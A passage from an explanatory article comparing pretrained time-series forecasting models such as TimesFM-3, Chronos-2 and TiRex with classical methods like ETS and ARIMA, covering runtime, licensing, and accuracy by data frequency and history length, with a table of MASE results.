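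Oreshkin and colleagues report that forecasting took 3,976 minutes with MOIRAI-Large, 2,103 with Chronos-Base, 420 with ARIMA, 155 with TimesFM and 46 with the N-BEATS network trained on simulated data. Training that small network took about 16 hours on eight graphics processors, but only its developers have to do this. Automatic ETS took about 0.06 seconds per series in the M4 test by Qi and colleagues. For a few annual series, forecasting time is negligible with any of these models.

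The licence may matter more. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's weights, so a company can't use them for its sales forecasts.

### Evidence by frequency and length

Pretrained models have their clearest advantage on data recorded very frequently. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that uses newly arriving data, TimesFM ranked first of 12 methods on six-minute readings and ETS ranked last by squared error. By percentage error, ETS ranked ninth, ahead of ARIMA. These series gain 240 values a day, so the rankings don't show how the methods would perform on yearly series.

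On monthly data, the advantage depends on the length of the history. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the 1,000 M4 series 18 months ahead from the latest 24 observations, the latest 48, and the full history, which was typically about 280 months. The table gives the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
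| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Average of ETS, ARIMA and Theta | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| ETS, chosen automatically | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |

With two years of data, TiRex's error was 9 per cent lower than ETS's. With four years, the simple average of three classical methods had caught up with the pretrained models. We can't apply the two-year result to 24 years of annual data, because much of the difficulty with two years of monthly data is estimating the seasonal pattern, which annual data doesn't have. The pretrained models may also have seen some of these series in training.

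The advantage disappeared on newer data. The same study used the previous 240 months to forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. ARIMA had the lowest MASE (0.540), but its difference from TimesFM-3 (0.607) wasn't statistically significant. TimesFM-3 lost accuracy mainly on a few series where it extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 interest rate cuts, an error that Holt's method also makes.

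For yearly series, the evidence favours networks trained on thousands of similar series, as the hybrid was in M4. For an isolated annual series, only the results here from networks trained on simulated data rule out overlap between training and test data, and those networks did no better than ARIMA. None of these studies tests TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 or TiRex against ETS on yearly data.

There is even less evidence for the shortest records. The M4 yearly series each have at least 13 observations for fitting. The tourism collection has 518 yearly series, some with only seven, and Oreshkin and colleagues note that the naive forecast was particularly hard to beat there. Neither M4 nor GIFT-Eval contains half-yearly data.

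A company with a hundred annual series could run its own test by forecasting next year's values with a damped trend and with a pretrained model, then comparing both forecasts with the actual figures when they arrive. The pretrained model cannot have trained on those figures. The test would give a hundred errors for each method, but all from the same year, so one recession could decide the result.
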